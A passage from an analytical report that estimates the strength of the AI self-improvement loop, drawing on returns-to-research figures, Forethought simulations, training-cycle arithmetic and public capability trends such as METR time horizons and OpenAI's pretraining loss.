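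Two other omissions affect the estimate of r in opposite directions. A company's progress depends partly on ideas from universities and other companies, not only on its own staff and chips. If that outside research has grown more slowly than the company, total effort has grown more slowly than the company's own effort, and the true r is higher than the estimate. Companies also buy training data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, the efficiency figures include the benefits of better data but the effort figures leave out its cost, so the estimate of r is too high. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what companies spend on data.

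Using a company's total research spending instead of counting each input separately would require adjusting that spending for price changes. No existing price index fits the mix of inputs, because chips get cheaper quickly and researchers do not. The available estimates also don't show how spending has changed over time.

### The range that these figures allow

Dividing the growth rates gives the following values of r:

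| Yearly growth in efficiency | Effort grows 2-fold | 3-fold | 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models, pretraining) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2.5-fold (frontier models, pretraining) | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

For efficiency growth of three- to tenfold, r lies between about 0.9 and 3.3. The top value is hard to defend because it combines the fastest estimate of efficiency growth with the slowest growth in staff and ignores compute. With effort growing 2.7- to 3.2-fold, the range narrows to 0.95 to 2.3. Apart from the omission of AI labour, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the estimates of algorithmic progress.

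Cunningham and colleagues use r = 1, dividing threefold growth in efficiency by threefold growth in effort. This is cautious because the threefold efficiency figure covers only pretraining and comes from a 2024 study. Using the tenfold estimate instead would give r = 2.1. This change alone would more than double the loop strength, raising a loop from 0.6 to above the threshold.

Whether acceleration would sustain itself depends as much on how heavily experiments rely on compute as on r. Most of the values of r for three- to tenfold growth are above 1, but they come from years when companies were buying ever more chips, so they do not make self-sustaining acceleration likely. If compute stopped growing and experiments still needed as much of it, acceleration would sustain itself in the Cobb-Douglas model from the previous section only if r multiplied by labour's weight exceeded 1. At a weight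 of 0.41, r would have to be above 2.4, just beyond the top of the narrower range. If better algorithms reduced the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduced the compute needed to run AI researchers, the threshold for r would return to 1, and most of the range would be above it.

### Whether the past applies to AI researchers

Even a precise historical value of r would mostly describe research done by humans. Cunningham and colleagues can apply it to AI only by assuming that, as algorithms improve, the difficulty rises equally for people, AI systems and experiments. An AI system might instead find the easy improvements quickly and then fail to find harder ones.

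METR saw this pattern when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Based on interviews with contributors, Cunningham and colleagues report that each 1 per cent gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who soon take all the fruit within reach. If AI research in general works this way, running more copies of the same model would bring much lower returns than hiring more people has brought.

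The evidence is thin, because the agents' curve comes from a single run on one task that people had already optimised heavily. The experiment also used a fixed model, whereas a self-improvement loop produces a better model each cycle. If each new model could find much harder improvements than the last, the loop could be strong even if every model's progress levelled off quickly. METR's experiment is therefore better evidence against relying on more AI researchers than against relying on more capable ones.

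The same doubt applies to research conditions that will change. Forethought suggests that each increase in training compute may have given researchers a new supply of easy ideas, because nobody had yet looked for algorithms that work at that scale. If compute stopped growing, that supply would end and r might fall sharply. This is one reason for halving the estimate to between 0.5 and 2.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because growing compute made those methods worth looking for. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for methods that work in small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Forethought adds that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so researchers can learn something about large runs from small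 ones.

This reply shows that the old ratio need not collapse, but it doesn't show that enough good small-scale ideas exist. The closest evidence is Gundlach and colleagues' figure of a 1.5-fold yearly gain for small models, which would put r well below 1 if effort grew threefold a year. That value of r is probably too low, because it compares progress on small models with the growth of companies that worked mostly on large ones.

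In the long run r must fall, because no amount of research can improve an algorithm beyond its physical limits. Forethought sees no reason for those limits to lie just above human ability. It estimates that the first AI systems able to replace a company's researchers will probably take far more computation to train than a human brain performs while growing up, which would leave much room for improvement. This argument is about how long a high r could last, and it isn't evidence that r is above 1 today. It does suggest that the sooner AI takes over the research, the more of the easier ideas will remain, and the more likely r is to be above 1 at that point.

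## From better algorithms to a stronger next model

A better algorithm strengthens the loop only once researchers use a model that it has improved. There are several steps between discovering an algorithm and having a better research assistant, and each can delay or reduce the gain.

### The path to the next model

Researchers first have to check that an improvement is real, usually by trying it on small models and then testing whether it still works at larger scale and in combination with other recent changes. The company then settles on a recipe and starts training. Kaplan describes two stages of training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to write code, solve science problems and act as a helpful assistant. Staff must then test the finished model and connect it to their tools before it can speed up the next round of research.

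Testing can become the main constraint on this path. Burtsev's operational closure, the fraction of a potential gain that reaches the next system, may fall as AI produces more results. Burtsev notes that human review, experiments and the secure running of AI-written code can all become bottlenecks. For example, if a company can test 20 changes a month and its AI systems go from proposing 20 a month to proposing 200 of the same quality, nine-tenths of the potential gain has to wait for testing.

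Some improvements need no training run. A company can give its current model better instructions and tools, or run it at lower numerical precision to save compute, and its researchers benefit within days. How much a model can improve without retraining is uncertain.

### How the length of a cycle limits acceleration

Suppose a company takes ten months to complete the loop once. AI then makes the research ten times faster, and the company later halves the length of its training run.

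| Step | Starting cycle (months) | Research 10 times faster | Training run also halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding improvements | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Testing and combining them | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Training run | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Final checks and handover to researchers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole cycle | 10 | 4.6 | 3.1 |

Making research ten times faster makes the whole cycle only 2.2 times faster, and even instantaneous research would leave a cycle of four months. If the loop strength is 1.5, each extra gain grows by half with each pass through the cycle. Over a year, it could multiply by about 1.6 at the original cycle length and by at most 3.4 with instantaneous research. Companies can release models more often by starting work on one while another is training, but each gain still has to pass through all the steps before it can help with research.

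A company can shorten its training runs by giving up some capability. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given model, the company can train a better model in the usual time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, estimates how much this trade slows acceleration. In Davidson's central case, ignoring training time, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. Including training time raises the number to six, because the company uses one doubling to halve the training run. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20 per cent longer. Training time matters most in the fastest scenarios. In an extreme case where one doubling of efficiency would have been enough, the company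 needs two.

That estimate assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also models a company that automates its research suddenly, while its training runs are still long. The company uses half of its training compute to look for better algorithms and half to keep retraining its AI. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the equations, a convenient end point for comparison, not a forecast.

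| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining now makes the process two to three and a half times as long. Davidson estimated in early 2025 that a typical leading training run took about three months. He concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless runs have already become much shorter or companies can improve their models a great deal without retraining. The gradual case seems closer to what has happened since. AI has taken over research work in stages, which gives companies time and a reason to shorten their runs. Davidson's estimates assume that a training run can be divided among enough chips to finish sooner. If it can't, the delay would be larger in both cases.

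### A loop that needs only some skills

The new model only has to be better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which makes AI useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability enters their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency. Broad capability also improves as algorithms do, but they model it as having no effect on the loop.

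Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much each efficiency gain adds to it. Suppose efficiency doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third. If every doubling adds 8 points on a test of broad ability, the yearly gains are 8, 16 and 32 points. If each doubling instead adds 8 points in the first year, 4 in the second and 2 in the third, the score rises by 8 points every year. AI research would then be accelerating rapidly while AI's usefulness elsewhere improved at a constant pace.

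Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and larger training runs might be enough to make them better at improving algorithms too. In other kinds of work, a shortage of suitable data could hold AI back. They acknowledge that this split is a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably also cover mathematics, programming and other work that is easy to check, and it could spread further. For instance, an AI system trying to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn new skills from very few examples, which would help in almost every field.

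Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt most forecasts of explosive progress because of a similar distinction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Most tests of AI's research ability use verifiable tasks, such as making a program faster. Choosing a hypothesis, deciding what evidence would settle it and recognising a dead end are much harder to score.

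Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents on the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' results as if for a conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

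The agents' initial ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They also gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Automated reviews identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their credit for AI models unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

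Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Both companies have since released stronger models. But the scores were so low that reviewer bias probably doesn't explain them. The test shows that these agents could not replace a research team on such questions. It is weaker evidence about the self-improvement loop, because companies can let AI do the engineering while people supply the judgement.

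How much this matters depends on whether verifiable improvements alone can keep the loop going. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay accompanying the study, says that AI can speed up narrow work such as making models more efficient, and that companies already use it this way. But it says such work is unlikely to lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. If open-ended research is necessary and stays slow, it would keep the overall gain small, as Amdahl's law describes. The essay adds that open-ended research may not be necessary.

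The model of Cunningham and colleagues shows why that concession matters. Gains in algorithmic efficiency are fairly easy to verify, so a company could have a strong narrow loop even if its models were poor at writing original papers. The objection is stronger against the claim that such a loop could run for long, because some of the improvements it needs may be much harder to find and check than others.

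### Growth spurts and ceilings

AI will probably help more with some parts of model-building than with others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where ideas can be tested with few resources, such as making a finished model run faster or getting better answers out of it. They expect less help with new model architectures, which take a lot of resources to test. This unevenness can make progress accelerate for a while and then stall.

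Suppose that building a model requires two processes, perhaps pretraining and reinforcement learning, and that each uses 50 units of compute. AI makes one of them more efficient, while the other stays as it is. Because the costs add, overall efficiency follows the formula

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes.

| Efficiency of the process AI improves | Total compute | Overall efficiency | Share of compute used by that process |
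|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 100 | 1 | 50 per cent |
| 2 times | 75 | 1.33 | 33 per cent |
| 10 times | 55 | 1.82 | 9 per cent |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 1.98 | 1 per cent |
| Unlimited | 50 | 2 | none |

Even unlimited progress on a process that initially uses half the compute only doubles overall efficiency. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law, with compute in place of time. The feedback also weakens as the AI-assisted process improves. At first, a 1 per cent improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent, but once the process is ten times as efficient, a further 1 per cent improvement adds only 0.09 per cent.

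The stall can come early. Suppose the loop would have a strength of 4 if AI could improve both processes equally, and β, the exponent for how quickly research gets harder, is 1. If AI can improve only one of them, overall progress accelerates until efficiency has risen by 20 per cent. The pace peaks there, only about 11 per cent above its starting level, and then falls. Measuring only how well AI improves that process would greatly overstate the strength of the company's loop.

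A stall like this need not be permanent. Once the first process takes little effort, nearly all the remaining effort goes into the second, so even a small improvement there becomes valuable. If AI learns to help with the second process, progress can speed up again. That is more likely if the obstacle was a lack of attention than if results were hard to check.

Other gains have a natural ceiling. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. If they run at 50 per cent of the chip's theoretical speed, better kernels could at most double efficiency. AI agents are well suited to optimising kernels because they can check the results with a timer, so they might achieve most of this improvement quickly. These gains would be real, but it would be a mistake to extrapolate from them because little room for improvement would remain.

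In Burtsev's model, the same reasoning applies to a whole approach to AI, and research gets harder as capability nears the limit of current methods. With the model's illustrative settings and feedback of constant strength, a reproduction number that starts at 1.5 falls to 1 when AI is a third of the way to that limit, and to 0.75 when it is halfway. A new architecture could move the limit further away and push the number back above 1, so a loop can cross that threshold more than once.

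### Simulating years of progress in one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, combines feedback, growing difficulty and a final ceiling in one simulation. It begins when a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The company's compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the research for safety or legal checks. Davidson and Houlden draw the inputs at random from these ranges:

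| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research (r), adjusted for fixed compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when parallel labour doubles (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where r is the return to research. In the middle case, r starts at 1.2, and each doubling at first takes about 0.97 times as long as the one before. The return then falls steadily to zero at the limits of software. It drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress slows from then on.

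The simulation gives a 57 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and an 18 per cent chance that at least ten years do. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are 41 and 12 per cent. A year of progress means overall progress at recent rates, including the contribution of growing compute. Three such years took AI from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT. Forethought warns against trusting the exact numbers, but thinks they support the rougher conclusion that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast. Progress thirty times as fast would, in its view, require a major change in how AI works.

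The probability of making three years of progress in one year depends mostly on the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. A constant sixfold speed-up would achieve that in a year. Under their assumptions, the initial speed-up has a 60 per cent chance of being at least that large, which is close to the simulation's 57 per cent. The result is therefore little evidence that the loop would sustain itself. Feedback matters more over shorter periods. With a constant speed-up, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be about 21 per cent, roughly half of what the simulation gives.

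The initial speed-up is partly a guess. In a survey of five AI researchers, estimates of how much such systems would speed up overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. A simple Cobb-Douglas economic model gave a 15-fold speed-up of software progress, and Davidson and Houlden chose a middle value of 8 to be cautious. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 instead, the speed-up would be at most about 4.5-fold, too little to fit three years of progress into one at a constant pace. The middle value of r also rests on judgements like those behind Forethought's earlier range of 0.5 to 2.

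The estimate of how far software is from its limits has the weakest support. Davidson and Houlden first estimate that training the AI researchers will take between a hundred and a million times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning. They then estimate possible improvements on human learning, such as better data, which might make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, and a fundamentally better learning algorithm, which might contribute another factor of 3 to 30. Multiplying all the ranges together gives a factor between 10^4 and 10^14. They lower the upper end to 10^10 because the higher figure seemed extreme and some gains might overlap.

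They give no reason to rule out a better learning algorithm bringing a factor of 300, or only 2. Known physical limits do little to narrow the range, but the range strongly affects the results, because ten years of progress cannot happen if the limits are less than ten years away. The limits are that close in two-fifths of the simulated draws, whatever the other inputs. If the range extended to 26 years instead of 16, they would be that close in only one-fifth.

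Forethought also tested two variations. The first added training time, which changed the one-year probabilities by no more than two percentage points, partly because training runs in the model can get longer again when progress slows. In the second, AI's help grows over five years instead of arriving all at once. This is more realistic, since AI already does much of the work, but it required new ranges for r and for the distance to the limits. The chance of three years' progress in one hardly changed, at 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years' progress in one rose to 32 per cent. Forethought attributes this rise to the new ranges, which were more aggressive, so it isn't evidence that a gradual start makes an explosion larger.

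## What public capability trends show

Outsiders cannot observe most of the links in the loop, but they can test the models it produces. If the loop is getting stronger, each new model should arrive sooner or improve more on the last, and a chart of capability over time should become steeper. Several public charts became steeper between 2024 and 2026, though AI's contribution to AI research is only one possible reason.

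### Finding a change in slope

To test for acceleration, an analyst usually fits one straight line to models released before a breakpoint date and another to models released after it. The ratio of the two slopes measures the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the breakpoint for its capability index, ECI, in April 2024 and finds that the best score has grown about 90 per cent faster since then. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on this index, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

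Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one. As a commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out, an analyst can use the extra freedom to fit the last data point exactly. A fairer test is how well a curve predicts models left out of the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this test to eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this.

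Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep bending upward did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. A one-time change of method would produce two lines, while self-sustaining acceleration would produce a curve that keeps bending upward.

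The date of the change is more informative than its size, because the curve steepened in 2024, when AI gave researchers little help. Anthropic's output of code per engineer did not start to rise until 2025, and METR's first trial, early that year, found that programmers worked more slowly with AI. A capability curve can therefore become almost twice as steep with little or no feedback from AI.

### Two breakpoints for one model

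The more recent evidence of acceleration began with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic scored the model on AECI, its own version of the index, and estimated the change in slope with two different breakpoints:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio | Time from breakpoint to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 | 4.4 months |
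| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | 2 months |

The slope before the break is almost the same in both rows, but the slope after it more than doubles when the breakpoint moves by one model. The later breakpoint leaves only two months of data, so its slope of 67.4 points a year reflects a gain of about 11 points. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later, the same gain would have given a slope of about 45 points a year.

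Small errors in the scores matter just as much. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 extends about 3 points either side of its score. If AECI is similarly uncertain, an error of that size in one model's score would change a two-month slope by about 18 points a year, which is more than the slope before the break. The ratio of 4.3 is therefore very weak evidence of Anthropic's lasting pace. The ratio of 1.9 is more reliable, but it depends on the same final model.

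Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and compared both models with a trend line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was 1 point above the line, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, equivalent to about five months of progress at the earlier pace. One model this far above the line could be the start of a steeper trend or an outlier.

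The result also depends on whether the chart tracks one company or the whole industry. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, against 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month. Anthropic was behind, so part of its jump may have been catching up. Todd reports that when outsiders converted Mythos Preview's AECI score to Epoch AI's scale, the model was roughly on the industry trend, although the conversion is imprecise.

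### Models that outgrow the tests

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculates from METR's updated set of tasks that time horizons have doubled about every three and a half months since 2024, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, starting in October 2024.

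The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor does not affect the growth rate. An error that grows with the length of the task would distort it, for example if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

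However, a long trend is weak evidence about a recent change. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon, about 12 hours, had a wide 95 per cent interval (5.3 to 66 hours) because the model could already do most of the tasks. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Even if that figure is exact, the doubling time between the two models could be anywhere from about three weeks to two and a half years. At an 80 per cent success rate, Opus 4.6 was on the existing trend or slightly below it.

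The problem got worse as models improved. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged the results consistent with progress roughly on trend, based partly on additional information from Anthropic.

Harder tests take a lot of work to build. If a task takes a skilled person two weeks and METR wants three people to attempt it, timing that one task requires about 240 hours. Estimating the time takes much less work but is less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended the tests in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's latest account of these difficulties. METR added much longer tasks, with estimated human times, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's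 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Some capabilities kept growing exponentially on the new tests, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are closer to choosing a research direction than coding tasks are, but people have to judge the results, which can't be plotted as a number of hours. Outsiders therefore have better measurements of the skills that AI companies can most easily train than of the skills that may limit the loop.

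Evaluators also increasingly need the companies' help. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the publicly available Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on how well the model sped up NanoGPT training and on information from Anthropic.

In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1's ability to accelerate the company's internal research as "in line with current trends". This description is ambiguous because it could be true even if the current trend was much steeper than the one a year earlier.

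### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is measured on text, not on a set of tasks that a model could outgrow. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. The model gives a probability to each correct token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

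In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain found that this loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The typical probability the models gave the correct token therefore rose by about 2 per cent a year before the break and about 17 per cent a year after it. These slopes exclude an unreleased OpenAI model.

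The sevenfold ratio is so large partly because the earlier line is nearly flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. Some of the fall in 2026 therefore returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached with a larger model.

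Capability indices rose faster during those flat years. The acceleration appears about two years earlier in the indices than in loss, because loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. For the same reason, reinforcement learning cannot directly explain the faster fall in loss since February 2026.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using this loss to compare AI developers and set shared safety standards. He argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods mainly make use of that intelligence. If so, loss would measure progress more directly than a collection of benchmarks.

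Mowshowitz supports publication but objects that the measure covers only pretraining and that companies divide text into tokens differently. If a model has an average loss of 0.50 on a text of 100 tokens, an equally good model that divides the same text into 90 longer tokens has an average loss of 0.56. That difference is larger than two years of progress at OpenAI's old rate. GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4, and OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, the early slope could be too flat and the ratio of seven too high.

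Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. A company could also lower its loss on code by putting more code into the training data, without making the model better at anything else. In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on the measure, but objected that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

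These objections matter most when comparing companies or setting a legal limit. Within one company, the change in loss over time is still informative if the test text and the way it is split into tokens stay the same. OpenAI's record is good evidence that its pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence for a precise sevenfold acceleration.

### Why a curve might become steeper

Each explanation for a steeper curve makes a different prediction:

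| Explanation | What should happen | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model or more compute | One jump, then the old slope, while smaller models stay on the old line | Training compute and running cost of each model |
| More reinforcement learning | Fast gains on checkable tasks, which slow once this training uses much of the compute | Compute used for each stage of training |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Smaller gains on unfamiliar tests | Scores on tests that developers have never seen |
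| Release timing | A steep rise next to an unusually flat stretch | Dates when each model finished training |
| Unreleased models | A flat public curve, then a jump on release | Internal scores for all models |
| AI's help with research | A faster pace even after allowing for staff and compute | Yearly records of AI labour, staff and compute |

Model size fits the evidence from April 2026 well. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. Opus 4.7, from a cheaper line of models, stayed close to the old trend. It appeared too soon after Mythos Preview to have benefited much from it, so this isn't evidence against AI's help with research. Size is a weaker explanation for the rest of the year, since Kaplan says most Claude models released in 2026 used less training compute than outsiders assumed. Raschka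 would like to see the losses of OpenAI's models plotted against training compute. If the new models fell on the old line, compute would explain the change.

Companies can also use more compute each time a model answers. One reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests checking whether the cost of attempting METR's tasks has doubled faster than the time horizon. If the horizon rises from 6 to 12 hours and the cost of an attempt also doubles, replacing an hour of human work costs the same as before. If the cost rises eightfold, much of the gain came from spending more on compute, which cannot keep growing at that rate. Redwood Research itself thinks such spending probably accounts for little of the recent progress.

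Reinforcement learning is the best explanation for the acceleration of 2024. It fits the timing, and the gains were largest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of earlier data, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change.

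A company can quickly multiply its compute for reinforcement learning while that compute is a small part of its total, but not once it is a large part. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. Even if the faster doubling lasted only two years, it would still leave time horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been. METR's November tests still found exponential growth, which is some evidence against an early slowdown, but the prediction extends through 2027.

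Benchmark scores can understate or overstate progress. They stop rising once models get nearly every question right, even if the models keep improving. Tuning models to a benchmark raises their scores faster than their general ability. Anthropic's index is harder for outsiders to check than Epoch AI's because it includes internal benchmarks. New tests such as METR's help to detect tuning, but a company might also train heavily on programming because programming matters for AI research. The resulting gains would be narrow but would still strengthen the loop.

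Release dates can make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose a company's models improve by 5 points every three months, but it releases one model two months late and the next on time. The public sees a gain of 5 points in five months, then another 5 in one month. The apparent rate jumps from 12 to 60 points a year, although the company improved by 20 points a year throughout. Epoch AI's conclusions held when it filled in daily values between releases, but this check only keeps clusters of releases from counting too heavily and doesn't show when a company finished each model. Unreleased models leave a larger gap in the public data, which METR could fill for Anthropic only because it had inside access.

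AI's help with research was too small to explain the jump in April. Todd put the true labour speed-up at about 1.6 times, enough to make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, whereas Mythos Preview seemed to deliver six months of progress in two. By November, Anthropic staff had reported much larger labour speed-ups, which made AI assistance a more plausible explanation. This new evidence came from how researchers worked, which capability charts don't show.

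### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author known for early forecasts of cheap solar power, made a detailed sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and is superhuman at some narrow tasks, but estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

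Naam argues that real AI research is harder than the tasks in METR's tests, so a long time horizon does not mean that a model can do a researcher's job. Large gains in AI-written code or experiment speed lead to much smaller improvements in models. Naam finds no sign of runaway acceleration in measured progress, even though companies put exponentially more resources into research. As ideas get harder to find, better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace. Naam also sees OpenAI's data as evidence that the self-improvement loop is weak.

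Naam still expects AI to improve much faster than nearly any other technology. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he might be making the same mistake, and that the question needs better data.

The argument about resources is the strongest part. A straight line on an index is weak evidence of feedback if keeping it straight takes ever more chips and staff. But Naam's point about maintaining the pace also makes it harder to infer a weak loop from a straight line. If progress would have slowed without AI, then AI could be contributing a lot even though the pace is constant.

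Todd's article is the best-known collection of evidence for acceleration, though it appeared months before Naam's essay and so isn't a reply to it. Besides benchmarks and revenue, Todd points to the price of computing power. Rental prices for AI chips had historically fallen by about 30 per cent a year, but rose by 30 per cent in four months. Companies would pay more for the chips that run AI if its labour were becoming more valuable, but also if ordinary customers wanted more coding help, so the rise is weak evidence about research. Todd concluded that it was too early to tell whether progress was accelerating, and thought the most plausible explanation for Mythos Preview's benchmark results was a fluke or an unusually large training run.

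The later evidence is harder to reconcile with Naam's estimate. He judged the loop five to ten times too weak to reach the threshold, which implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. If that strength were constant, feedback would make progress only 11 to 25 per cent faster than growth in outside inputs would on its own. Cotra, writing in November about METR's investigation, attributes most of a doubling of Anthropic's pace to AI. If feedback steadily produced the full doubling, the loop strength would be 0.5. Naam's estimate would then be too low by a factor of 2.5 to 5, but he would still be right that the loop was below the threshold.

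### From pace to cause

A trend can show that progress has become faster if it covers enough models and the tests are consistent. The evidence of faster progress is strong for the change in 2024 and suggestive for 2026, when public data were sparser and the best models were often unreleased. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that anyone who accepts that progress is faster must raise their estimate of at least one link in the loop. For example, someone who doubts that AI greatly increased research labour should conclude that research effort produces more progress than they had thought.

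That argument works only if outside inputs did not also grow faster. If a company's index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the company might have doubled the growth rates of its staff and compute, or AI feedback with a strength of 0.5 might have doubled the pace. Both could produce the same curve, so telling them apart requires records of research inputs as well as model scores.

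## What company disclosures leave undetermined

Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of the internal information that capability curves leave out. Combined with the estimates for the other links, their figures put the loop's strength anywhere from about 0.1 to a little above 1, so they don't show which side of the threshold it is on.

### The 15 per cent threshold

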